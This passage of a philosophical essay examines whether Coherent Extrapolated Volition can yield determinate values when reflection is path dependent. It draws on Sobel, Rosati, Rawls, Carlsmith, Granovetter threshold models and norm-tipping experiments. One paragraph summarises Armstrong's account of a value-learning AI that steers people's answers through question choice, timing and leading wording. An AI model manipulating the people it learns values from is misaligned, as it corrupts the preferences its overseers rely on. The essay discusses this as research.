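CEV's defenders have another reply. crazy88, the pseudonymous co-author of a LessWrong post on CEV and moral philosophy, points out that idealizing theories try to define what is valuable for a person, so they need a plausible answer in every case. CEV is meant to help a machine find out what people value well enough to produce a good future, so it can be imperfect. But Enoch's watch is relevant here too, because an imperfect watch is useful only if there is a correct time for it to approximate. If your values on some question are unsettled until you reflect, and different orders of reflection would settle them differently,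 the machine has no correct answer to approximate.

### Tasting one life after another

Sobel's ice cream test works because the tester can cleanse the taster's palate. Philosophers in the 1980s and 1990s already disagreed about whether anyone could do the same for whole lives.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, criticized the philosopher Richard Brandt's proposal that the good is what you would want after "cognitive psychotherapy", a process of repeatedly and vividly calling to mind every relevant fact from the science of the day, publicly available evidence and logic. Brandt wanted the facts to come up "at an appropriate time", so somebody has to decide when that is. Sobel later wrote that he, Velleman, Rosati and Loeb had all doubted that anyone could perfectly forecast what each life open to them would be like.

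Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable because you cannot evaluate some lives without experiencing them, and experiencing one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. His simplest example is first kisses. You can't find out what each of your possible first kisses would be like by trying them in turn, because only one can be first.

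Whole lives would affect one another more deeply. Someone who had lived as a soldier and then as a monk might find the monastery a relief. Someone who had been a monk first might find a soldier's life unbearable, or thrilling after so much quiet. Neither would learn what the second life is like for a person who has lived only that life.

Sobel therefore considered erasing the person's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. This stops earlier lives from influencing later ones, but the difficulty then arises in the final comparison. A person who recalls a devout life alongside dozens of others, most of them secular, may no longer feel what made it worth living. Recalling so many lives at once might also drive the person insane. A designer could require that the person stay sane, but anyone who could stay sane through this might be too unlike the original person to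 speak for them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying worry that human limitations help shape how people value things, so removing them may remove part of what makes valuing possible.

Erasing memories also requires a decision about how far back to go. If someone were reset to age 18 before each life, a different version of them would experience it than if they were reset to age 40. Separate copies could live the lives in parallel without any erasing, but something would still have to compare their reports.

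Contrast could also bias the person making that comparison. Sobel suggested that someone who had known near-perfect lives might see their ordinary self as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that this self would be better off dead. The ordinary life would seem worse only because it came after much better ones.

Rosati (1995) argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that the problem begins with choices such as whether to lead a religious life or a secular one, or a life in the arts or in business. Each choice would make you a different person with different loves and hates. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, contrasts such choices with choosing an ice cream. Eating licorice instead of peach leaves your tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding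 which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An advisor able to appreciate both lives fully would have to be so "chameleon-like" that it had no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring either.

Rosati also doubted that such an advisor would have authority over the actual person. The advisor would need empathy to understand how your blunt criticism hurts your friends, but if you have none, you may not care what an empathetic version of you would want. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied to a related part of Rosati's argument by counting people's ideals about what kind of person to be among their motivations. Someone who wished to be more empathetic would then have a reason to listen to the advisor, but people without that wish would lack that particular reason.

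Norlin argued that Rosati had shown only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He added that her objections apply only to theories that require knowing everything, and that a theory could instead be based on what you would want if you knew all you are capable of knowing. That avoids the chameleon problem but makes the result depend more on the procedure. If you can absorb only a thousand books out of millions, somebody has to choose the thousand, and the ones you read first will affect which others you can understand.

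Another response is to demand less precision. In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, Gwern argues that Sobel's case depends on requiring a judge who never errs, a standard no moral system could meet. Stephen Campbell, a critic Gwern discusses, proposed comparing lives two at a time and accepting a roughly accurate ranking, much as people accept rough rankings of ice cream flavors. Anton Tupa denied that a judge needs to take up a life's point of view to assess it. If Tupa is right, much of the problem about order disappears, because a judge could study the soldier's life and the monk's life without living either. Gwern's reply helps less, because a judge can err only if a correct ranking exists, and a believer in path dependence doubts that there is one for lives such as these.

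### Vagueness and bad orders

Sobel's "too many voices" objection arises even without exotic experiences, because your outlook changes over time. An idealized version of you as you are today may give different advice from an idealized version of you next year. Picking one moment seems arbitrary, and combining the advice requires a rule for weighing one version's wishes against another's.

Many people find such disagreement harmless. A commenter on crazy88's post noted that the CEV proposal had included considering a spread of possibilities from the beginning, and said that the only limit on the number of voices is what the available hardware can model. A reader of Gwern's summary compared the value of a life to baldness. A definition of baldness shouldn't distinguish between two heads that differ by a few hairs. Likewise, if some well-informed versions of you recommend one life and some recommend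 another, perhaps neither life is better for you. Another reader observed that some comparisons are easy anyway, such as a day with a good book against a day of being beaten up by baboons.

Carlsmith accepts part of this. He doubts that many of his idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, and he agrees that bald people exist even though the word "bald" has no sharp boundary. But the comparison with baldness fits some cases better than others. People hesitate over whether a borderline case counts as bald, whereas reflection in two different orders could produce two confident people with opposite values, each of whom thinks the other went wrong. How harmless that is depends on what they disagree about and how often it happens.

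A designer could also try to reduce the number of voices by ruling out bad orders. Sobel's ice cream test shows that this is possible in principle. For example, we can tell that someone should not first read a moral argument after three nights without sleep, even if we don't know where the argument leads. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, doubted that this could go far enough, because he thought there were too many possible idealizations to choose among without looking at their results, and judging the results would require an independent standard.

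Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose you are an altruist and learn that it would do the same to you. You now think of this as brainwashing, but after reading the novel you would think you had learned something from it. Carlsmith discusses a test suggested by Carl Shulman: distrust any influence that could have persuaded you of anything, as a hypnotic pattern of pixels might. The novel passes because it persuades only through its content. Love of your hometown may fail, since you would have loved another town if you had grown up there. You can therefore use the test to identify some bad influences, but not to decide whether to read the novel, or whether to read a great defense of altruism first.

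Averaging over many orders works only under certain conditions. Suppose an ice cream taster's liking for chocolate is 6 and for vanilla 5, and whichever flavor comes first gets 2 extra points for novelty. Chocolate wins 8 to 5 when it comes first, and vanilla wins 7 to 6 when it comes first. The averages are 7 for chocolate and 6 for vanilla, so averaging recovers the one-point preference for chocolate that the taster had before the test.

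Suppose someone would rate the monk's life 8 and the soldier's 4 after living as a monk first, and would reverse the scores after living as a soldier first. Each life averages 6, although neither version of the person thinks the two lives are equally good. If the first life changed the person's values, there may have been no stable preference for the averaging to recover.

The post by crazy88 and its co-author suggests using a parliament, an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The machine would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade on that person's behalf. Nobody would have to live several lives in sequence, so the problems with memory would not arise. But no member would have lived all the others' lives, and somebody would have to choose the members. If most possible lives would drive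 the person insane, a random selection could produce a parliament in which most members are insane.

The choice of seating rule matters even if everyone is sane. Suppose designers try 1,000 orders of the same experiences, and 700 of them lead to a religious outlook and 300 to a secular one. If each order gets a seat, the religious outlook has a majority, but if the two outlooks get equal representation, they tie. Carlsmith compares asking which seating rule is best to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best one.

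### Arranging a group's reflection

These philosophers mostly wrote about one person at a time. Fumagalli, in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, sets aside judgments about social welfare because they bring additional complications. A designer of CEV has to deal with them, because the people in the model become part of one another's experience. Whether you read the egoist novel before or after meeting someone affects that person too. If the machine improves some people's reasoning before everyone else's, they may persuade the rest before anyone can answer their arguments.

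In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) describes how an artificial agent that learned its values by asking people questions could steer the answers. It could choose which questions to ask which people, ask them when they were tired or alert, and use leading questions or ambiguous language. Armstrong was worried about an agent that did this on purpose, but an honest designer also has to choose whom to ask first, when to ask, and how to word the questions.

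The order in which people meet can change which side of a question the majority ends up on. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara have views of 0, 50 and 100, and whenever two of them meet, both adopt the average of their views. If Bob meets Ann and then Cara, Ann ends at 25 and the other two at 62.5, so a majority is above 50. If he meets Cara and then Ann, Cara ends at 75 and the other two at 37.5, so a majority is below 50.

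More discussion would remove this difference. If Bob kept meeting each of them in turn, all three would approach 50 under either schedule. A designer could therefore say that the only mistake was stopping too early.

But suppose that people ignore anyone whose view is more than 60 points from their own. If Bob meets Ann first, they both move to 25, which leaves them 75 points from Cara, and neither will ever listen to her. If he meets Cara first, they both move to 75 and stop listening to Ann. The majority ends at 25 or 75 depending on whom Bob meets first, and further discussion won't change either result. With this rule, Bob ends up closer to the first person he met, whereas without it he ends up closer to the last.

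## Views that accept several endpoints

In the last example, the majority ends at 25 or at 75 depending on whom Bob meets first. A designer could accept that extrapolation is path dependent, and that neither number is the group's one true view, and still find the results useful. Both numbers are below 90, so the designer could act only on that fact. Alternatively, the designer could hold that whichever view the group reaches is right for that group because the group reached it, just as the winner of a fair election deserves the office even if rain on polling day decided the result.

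### Caution in CEV

From the beginning, CEV included a version of the more cautious reply. Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. Spread is unpredictability. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you got one but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard the wish would be to explain to your present self. You would agree with a short-distance wish as soon as someone explained it, a medium-distance wish would seem obvious only after long education and argument, and a long-distance wish would be incomprehensible to you.

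All three weaken the machine's case for acting, and they weaken the case for promoting something faster than the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky thought this might not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably did justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecake they have. Similarly, the machine should need less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one.

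Where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the machine should leave the options open and wait. LessWrong's page on CEV quotes Yudkowsky applying this to reflection with several attractors. The machine should act only on the coherent parts and "hold satisficing avenues open", preserving the acceptable routes without choosing among them. If spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

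This caution suits the modest job Yudkowsky had in mind, which he compared to emergency first aid for civilization. An approximate extrapolation might be enough for this job. For example, the machine might calculate a 99 percent probability that a perfect extrapolation would show 78 to 82 percent of people agreeing on some measure.

But spread includes only the variation that designers put into the model. Random events inside the simulation add to spread, but a decision that Bob meets Ann first doesn't unless the designers also run the version in which he meets Cara first. Yudkowsky's fallback of trying a second order of evaluation doesn't solve this problem, because if the first order gave a coherent answer, nobody would learn that the second gave a different one.

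### Keeping what every path agrees on

A stricter rule is to run every admissible procedure and act only on the robust core. For example, a town that owns a forest could keep it wild (A), build homes on it (B) or sell it for mining (C). Designers extrapolate the townspeople's values along three admissible paths, which rank the options A>B>C, B>A>C and A>C>B. They later consider a fourth path, which ranks the options C>A>B. The table shows which option wins each comparison.

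| Comparison | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Path 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A |
| A against C | A | A | A | C |
| B against C | B | B | C | C |

The first three paths share only the ranking "A over C". The designers can say that selling the forest for mining would be a mistake, since the town would prefer to keep it wild on all three paths, but they cannot choose between the wild forest and the homes.

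The economist Amartya Sen has long defended partial rankings of this kind, which order some pairs of options and leave others unranked. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. With three paths, the town has no optimal choice, but A and B are both maximal. Sen argues in *Reason and Justice* that the distinction between optimal and maximal is central to ethics and to judging theories of justice. A hungry person who cannot rank two meals should still eat one of them, because both are better than starving.

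Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, apply Sen's idea to policies on which people disagree about how bad inequality is, such as responses to a pandemic. Among other principles, they require a ranking to count a change as an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody, and to favor transfers from richer to poorer people. If two people have incomes of 40 and 90, moving 10 from the richer to the poorer gives 50 and 80, which is better however strongly you dislike inequality. Whether incomes of 55 each are better than 40 and 90 does depend on how strongly you dislike inequality, because the total falls from 130 to 110. A partial ranking can rank the transfer as an improvement and leave the other comparison open.

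Supervaluationism, a theory of vague words that Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, takes a similar approach. A sentence counts as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Someone with no hair is bald wherever you draw the line. For a borderline case, "he is bald" is neither true nor false.

On this theory, the sentence "there is a number of hairs at which baldness ends" is true because every way of drawing the line picks some number, yet no particular number is the right one. Similarly, each of the three paths ranks some option for the forest first, but no option comes first on all three. A designer who sees that every run produces a best outcome should therefore not conclude that every run produces the same one.

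### Which paths to admit

Adding the fourth path leaves the core empty, because the town prefers mining to the wild forest on that path. Removing the second path from the original three leaves two on which the town ranks A first, so keeping the forest wild becomes optimal. The designers can therefore get a clear recommendation, a partial one or none by changing which paths they admit, without learning anything new about the townspeople.

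More generally, admitting another path can remove verdicts from the core but never add any. Unanimity is also fragile when there are many paths. If 99 percent of the possible paths support a verdict and designers pick paths at random, the verdict has about a 37 percent chance of unanimous support among 100 paths, and less than a 1 percent chance among 500. Designers could require 95 percent agreement instead, but they would then have to decide how to count paths, the same choice faced by the designers who had to allot seats to religious and secular versions of a person.

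So a lot depends on what counts as a good reason to exclude a path. Suppose that on the fourth path, the townspeople heard the mining company's case before anyone else's. The Alignment Forum page *Normative extrapolated volition* proposes distinguishing valid arguments from ones that merely change people's minds by using conditions that the people themselves would endorse. If the townspeople today would say that no interested party should speak first, the designers can exclude the fourth path for a reason that doesn't depend on where it leads. If the townspeople are divided about this, or have never thought about it, it is unclear which paths to exclude. Supervaluationists face the same problem, since it is often vague which ways of making a word precise are acceptable.

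People also disagree about whose values to include. A commenter on Arbital's page imagines three people with different demands. Alice wants equal weight for everyone now living, Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to present influence, and old-fashioned Dennis wants equal weight for everyone who has ever lived. A designer who admits all three proposals will have a smaller core than one who admits only Alice's. To exclude the other two, the designer needs an argument about fairness, which the extrapolation has not supplied.

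### What the core leaves out

Even if extrapolation settles very little, people may still agree on something important. Arbital discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. You could work out what this person would want after learning that their preferences are circular. But if the answer varies wildly with how you explain the problem, Arbital advises falling back on simpler kinds of help, such as letting them choose their own toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisoned, since no explanation would make them want poison.

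This is sensible, but we don't need extrapolation to learn that people don't want to eat poison. A core of such verdicts could stop a powerful machine from doing terrible things, which is valuable. But it would do little to help anticipate moral growth, another of Yudkowsky's aims. He hoped extrapolation would reveal which of today's normal practices people would come to see as they now see slavery. Suppose people come to condemn such a practice on most paths, but on one admissible path they never stop accepting it. The verdict against it then drops out of the core, however good the arguments on the other paths were. The designers could exclude that path because it ends in acceptance, but they would then be choosing procedures by their results.

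A related problem is that requiring more agreement for "do this" than for preventing something depends on what counts as the normal course of events. Yudkowsky mentions aging and death as a rule of present life he would like to see replaced. Curing aging is a large positive change if the present world is the baseline, so it needs strong agreement, but it seems to need less if you describe it as preventing deaths. His distinction between narrow and broad ranges of futures helps only if there is a natural way to measure how broad a range is.

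Yudkowsky had second thoughts, which he left in the essay. He worried that if every large change needed broad agreement, people would find it too hard to move away from the programmers' first design. He therefore came to treat his rules about coherence and influence as features of a world that people might choose to live in, and he would include them in the starting procedure only if they didn't create too much inertia. He wanted a strong enough majority to be able to rewrite the procedure outright. Otherwise, a rule meant to prevent the machine from imposing the designers' values could preserve the designers' choices simply because they came first, which would be a kind of hysteresis.

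### Letting the path decide

The alternative is to stop looking for agreement among the paths and treat the one that people take as authoritative. The political philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, described how a process can make its own result right. He compared three cases:

- **Perfect procedural justice:** Several people want equal slices of a cake. If the person who cuts it gets the last slice, that person will cut it equally. Everyone knows beforehand what the right result is, and the procedure guarantees it.
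- **Imperfect procedural justice:** A criminal trial should convict the defendant only if the defendant is guilty. There is a right result, but even a properly run trial sometimes misses it.
- **Pure procedural justice:** People make a series of fair bets. Nobody can say beforehand who ought to end up with the money, and whatever distribution results is fair because the betting was fair.

Different results from extrapolation need not be a sign of error if the process is more like betting than like a trial. Two groups of gamblers can start with the same money, play by the same rules and finish with different winners, and neither group has grounds for complaint. People who expect reflection to converge on moral truth treat extrapolation like a trial, so they take different verdicts from different runs to mean that at least one run went wrong.

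Yudkowsky's attitude to multiple endpoints looks similar. He thought that starting from different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final definitions, each stable and best by its own standard. The machine could survey them to see whether one stood out. If none did, his response was "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up in a nice place to live. He accepted that the programmers' choices might hugely affect humanity's future, but said that a bird chirping outside their window might too.

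The comparison with the bird is only partly reassuring. Nobody chooses the bird's song for its effect on the future, whereas programmers can guess where their choices will lead and may prefer some outcomes. Yudkowsky would allow at least three attempts at an initial procedure, and calculated that choosing among three gives the programmers 1.6 bits of influence (one bit is the information in a choice between two equal options). Sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits, and he thought that anyone who needed that many was incompetent. Arbital adds that after a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

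An endpoint can also easily be best by its own standard. Carlsmith points out that if you brainwashed someone into wanting only paperclips, you could probably also get them to see the brainwashing as enlightenment. The requirement that people end up in a nice place to live rules out more endpoints, but it is a standard for the result that comes from outside the procedure. Rawls allows something like this when he describes a social system whose outcome is fair however things turn out, at least within a certain range.

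Yudkowsky treated CEV as a tool that had to work well enough, not as a process that would make its endpoint right. He wrote that "a CEV has no moral authority" and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions if a CEV conflicted with them. He could therefore tolerate several endpoints without believing that any of them was binding.

### Choosing values instead of finding them

Carlsmith gives a larger role to the person whose values are in question. If your idealized selves disagree, and no way of idealizing you is privileged, then investigating them further will not tell you what to value. At some point you have to choose, and your choice partly creates your values.

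He illustrates this with someone who believes that they should do whatever they would do if they were fully informed. Once they are fully informed, this belief implies that they should do whatever they would do now. But what they would do now is whatever they think they should do, so their reasoning is circular until they make a decision that isn't an attempt to match something else.

Carlsmith thinks this freedom would remain even if every procedure agreed, so on his view even the robust core is only very good advice. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self and the procedure that produced it.

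Carlsmith treats idealized selves as advisors. In one thought experiment, he imagines a ghostly copy of himself that can travel anywhere and watch how different choices turn out. The ghost may make more copies, build a civilization and eventually report what it values. Carlsmith would trust it at first, but less as it became harder to understand. Yudkowsky uses his measure of distance to build a similar decline in trust into a machine, but Carlsmith lets the person being advised decide when to stop listening.

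A group could take the same attitude, but someone has to choose. A person who decides between two possible future selves creates their own values, while a designer who picks one of several simulated futures for a population creates values for other people.

### Whether the path was fair and the people's own

Rawls's theory is hard to apply to simulations because, on his account, a fair procedure makes its outcome fair "only when it is actually carried out". Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara have $10 each. Fair bets could leave them with any division of the $30, including one in which Bob has all of it. If Bob took the others' money, he could not justify it by saying that fair bets might have led to the same result. Ann also would not owe him $10 just because an accurate model predicted that she would have bet it and lost.

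A designer who simulates one path and imposes the result is in a similar position to Bob. The simulation shows where people might have ended up by reflecting together, but if other paths lead elsewhere, people might have reached those endpoints too.

The designer could reply that Rawls himself relied on an imaginary procedure elsewhere. In his original position, representatives choose principles for a society without knowing whom they represent. Nobody has ever met under these conditions, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the argument as purely procedural. But the same entry explains that the representatives all have the same information and motives, so they have nothing to negotiate and the choice is determinate. Nobody needs to hold the meeting to learn its result. This reply fails for path-dependent extrapolation, the case where the designer needs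 it, because different runs can give different results.

The designer might also say that the simulation is a real process that the computer carries out. But fair bets bind people partly because they chose to make them. The townspeople made no choices in the simulation, and there might be nobody inside it who did, since Yudkowsky wanted the models to be too simple to be conscious.

People could instead agree beforehand to accept the result of one run, chosen by lottery. Arbital suggests that people who disagree about the answer might still agree on the method, and compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but both trust experiments. The comparison is imperfect, because the electron has a mass whatever method the scientists use. Still, a real-life agreement would give people a reason to accept the outcome, though only those who had agreed to it.

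They would also need to check that the procedure was fair, which can be hard to see. Bostrom's proposal for a parliament of moral views had its members bargain, and if they failed to agree, each had an equal chance of becoming dictator. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a flaw in this. Suppose that 99 percent of the members would create a world worth 1 to the majority, and 1 percent would create a hell worth −100. The value of the lottery to the majority is

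0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

A world worth nothing to the majority would be slightly better than that, so the 1 percent could demand all the resources in return for not creating hell. Everyone has an equal chance in the lottery, yet the arrangement gives a tiny minority control of the future.

The condition that a path be the people's own is easiest to meet if they live through it. Yudkowsky's rule about leaving options open allows this. The machine could prevent the outcomes that people would reject on every admissible path, and let them settle the rest in their own time. In the forest example, the machine would block the sale to the mining company and let the town choose between the wild forest and the homes. If another town in the same position chose differently, neither would have made a mistake.

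Some decisions cannot wait, though, and letting people decide for themselves does not ensure fair terms. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested improving people in small steps, each approved before the next begins, but noted that when a group does this, the early steps can change the balance of power. Those who gain from the first step then have more say over the second. Rawls held that people can rely on a fair procedure only if the background institutions are just. The people in Kuran's model who back the government out of fear lack such institutions, so a decision they reached in public would be a real decision but would not have the authority of the outcome of a fair bet.

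## Whether the starting equilibrium leaves a lasting mark

A group can stay in an equilibrium out of fear, as in Kuran's model, or because its members have come to share the values that sustain it. Reflection should affect these two cases differently, so a designer needs to know whether the starting equilibrium determines only what people do or also what they value.

### Thresholds

Granovetter studied choices between two options in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), focusing on cases where the advantages and drawbacks depend on how many other people choose each one. His main example is joining a riot, which gets safer as the crowd grows because the police can arrest only so many people. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person does. An instigator has a threshold of zero, and a cautious person might have one of 80 percent.

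In Granovetter's example, each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a demented troublemaker among them, although the crowds differ by only one person. He concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what a group does.

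To find where a crowd ends up, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by step t. Everyone whose threshold is at or below r(t) will have joined by the next step, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the crowd stops changing when F(r) = r. Small differences can matter in ordinary-looking crowds too. When thresholds follow a bell curve around 25, about six people riot if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly everyone riots if it is just over.

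Random variation in who turns up can have the same effect. Suppose a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent and each crowd is a random 100 of its residents. Granovetter calculated a 37 percent chance that a crowd contains no instigator, so nobody riots, and a 14 percent chance that a single instigator riots alone. About half the crowds would therefore do almost nothing, while others could riot on a large scale. An extrapolation that modeled a random sample of a population could vary in the same way.

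Granovetter started his crowds at zero and followed them to the first point where F(r) = r, but there may be other such points. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes similar work by the economist Thomas Schelling at about the same time. Schelling's main finding was that such a model may have several equilibria.

### One hundred people and two resting points

Suppose a town has 100 fathers, and the new norm is that fathers should take several months off work after a birth. Ten always support it, 70 support it if at least 40 people do, and 20 never support it. If 10 fathers support it today, the 70 conditional supporters see too few and hold back, so support stays at 10. If 80 support it today, the same 70 see enough and continue, so support stays at 80. Any starting level below 40 leads to 10, and any level of 40 or more leads to 80.

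Now suppose the town has 10 supporters and the government pays 30 of the conditional supporters to join. That makes 40 supporters, so the other 40 conditional supporters join without payment. When the payments end, the 30 who were paid see 80 supporters and have no reason to leave. The table compares this with other temporary payments.

| Starting support | Temporary payments | Support while they last | Support after they end |
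|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 people to join | 39 | 10 |
| 10 | 30 people to join | 80 | 80 |
| 80 | 40 people to stop | 40 | 80 |
| 80 | 41 people to stop | 10 | 10 |

This is hysteresis. Paying 29 people has no lasting effect, but paying 30 causes a lasting change that takes 41 payments to reverse. Someone who arrived in the town years later would find 80 supporters and no sign that anyone had been paid.

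### Extrapolating one person at a time

A designer could try to avoid this problem by extrapolating each father alone. Suppose Dan, one of the 70, learns all the relevant facts, thinks for a long time and concludes that he would support the norm if at least 40 people did. This may be reasonable, because a father who takes leave when almost nobody else does may lose his next promotion.

To get a yes or no from Dan, the procedure has to assume how many people support the norm. If it uses today's number, it returns whichever equilibrium the town is already in. It gets 10 supporters if it tells each father to imagine that nobody else supports the norm, and 80 if it tells each to imagine that everyone else does. Treating every number from 0 to 100 as equally likely would favor the norm, since 61 of those 101 numbers are at least 40. But a designer who thought new norms usually start with few supporters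 would give the low numbers more weight and could get the opposite answer.

The procedure could instead use the number of people who would support the norm after their own reflection. But whether the other conditional supporters would support it depends on what Dan and the rest would do, so the designer must again solve F(r) = r, which has two solutions.

Another possibility is to report Dan's conditional answer as it stands. That answer is accurate and stays the same whichever equilibrium the town is in, but a machine could not use it to decide whether to help the norm spread. Asking Dan whether he would rather live in the town with 10 supporters or the one with 80 would be more useful. His answer cannot be inferred from thresholds. Granovetter called the concept "purely behavioral", because a threshold shows when someone will act but not whether they think the act is right or like the result.

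### Stuck behavior and self-approving values

Granovetter's example is a group of delinquent boys whom the sociologist David Matza interviewed. Most of them did not think it was right to break the law and did not particularly want to. But none could admit this without losing status, so once a few boys set out to steal a car, the rest went along. Matza learned from the interviews that most of them disliked the outcome, which their thresholds alone would not have revealed.

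The fathers may be in the same position. Suppose all 70 conditional supporters privately want the new norm but fear what would happen at work. With 10 supporters, only the town's behavior is stuck. If the fathers could reflect together and speak safely, they would learn that 80 of them want the norm, whether they started from 10 supporters or 80, so the starting equilibrium would leave no mark on the result. This is preference falsification, and the people who expect reflection to remove differences are right about it. Behavior can also be stuck at 80 supporters, if the 70 privately dislike the norm and support it only to avoid looking like bad fathers.

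Suppose that people come to value whatever prevails. In a town where few fathers take parental leave, boys grow up believing that a man shows love by earning money and that taking leave is shirking. Boys in a town where most fathers take it grow up believing that a father who misses those months has missed something irreplaceable. The men in each town sincerely prefer to live in their own, even if they know exactly how the other town lives. Because people in both towns approve of the equilibrium that shaped them, reflection may not settle the choice between the two.

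Such values could deepen the mark by moving the thresholds. Suppose conditional supporters grow attached to the norm in a town with 80 supporters, so that their threshold falls by 2 each year, while in a town with 10 supporters it rises by 2 each year. After ten years, the threshold is 20 in the first town and 60 in the second. Moving the first town down would then take 61 payments instead of 41, and moving the second up would take 50 instead of 30. After 15 years at 80, the threshold is 10, so the ten unconditional supporters are enough to bring in all the conditional ones, and the town can no longer stay at 10. After 21 years at 10, the threshold is 82, and the town can no longer stay at 80.

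A designer who arrived at that point would find only one equilibrium in each town. Trying different levels of support within a town would always lead to the same answer, so that town's answer would look determinate, even though the two towns began with identical people.

Granovetter deliberately left this possibility out, taking preferences as given without asking where they came from. He also doubted that crowds transform people as much as they seem to, and suggested that even the members of a lynch mob change only their behavior, not their dispositions. This is more plausible for a brief event like a mob than for an equilibrium that lasts a generation.

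The two cases should look different once the pressure is gone. Making it safe to speak, or publishing a poll of what people want, should let people whose behavior is stuck change it, but should have little effect on people who value what they already have.

### Experiments on tipping

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a small committed group could overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Members saw only their own and their partners' choices, and did not know the group's size. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, who tried to establish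 a different one.

The experiment ran the groups in five pairs. In one group of each pair, confederates made up less than 25 percent of the population, and by the final round an average of only 6 percent of the ordinary players used the new name. In the other, confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, and most of the ordinary players switched to the new name in all five groups. In one pair, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

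These results fit a model in which people choose the name with the best expected payoff, based on roughly their last dozen interactions. For large populations, the model predicts a tipping point of 24.3 percent. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal figure. Earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 percent. The model's prediction rises as people remember more interactions, but it stays well below half even when they remember more than 100.

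The confederates were still in the groups when the researchers measured success, so the experiment shows that confederates can overturn a convention but does not directly show that the new one would survive without them. The model gives a reason to expect that it would, since someone who keeps meeting people who use the new name earns most by using it too. But nobody had any reason to care what the face was called, so the experiment can't show what happens when people want to leave an equilibrium.

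In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) gave people a reason to want change. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, most with 20 members. In each period, students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from choosing blue, so blue became the norm. The experimenters then gradually switched people's payoffs at random until everyone would earn more from green. Partners who chose different colors paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people choosing the other color, so the first people to leave blue paid the most. Everyone knew how quickly preferences were changing.

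The researchers calculated a tipping threshold for each society, the share of people who must have switched before even those who don't expect their own choice to speed up change will gain by following. It is

f = 0.5 − 0.5 × (b / p),

where b is the benefit of choosing the color you prefer and p is the maximum penalty. If the benefit is 14 percent of the penalty, the threshold is 43 percent, and if it is 40 percent of the penalty, the threshold is 30 percent. Some people will move earlier because they think it will help. Someone who expects their own switch to bring change forward by γ rounds has a personal threshold of

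0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × (b / p).

A person will go first only if this falls to zero. When the society's threshold is 43 percent, they must believe that one switch will bring change forward by about six rounds. At 30 percent, one and a half rounds are enough.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
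| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The researchers' model predicted that societies would change when the threshold was below about 35 percent and stay put when it was above. This was correct for 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. (VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' column on the version they published in 2021, gives a total of ten of 12 for the poll and public information, not nine.)

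The baseline result shows that extrapolation may need to do more than remove ignorance. These students knew that nearly everyone would come to prefer green, yet according to VoxEU, the share choosing it never passed 20 percent. If simulated people were given every relevant fact and their values were inferred from how they behaved under the same penalties, they would appear to want blue, even though they would answer green if asked which color they would like everyone to choose. The poll worked much like that question. It did not change the payoffs, but it gave people a reason to expect that others would switch.

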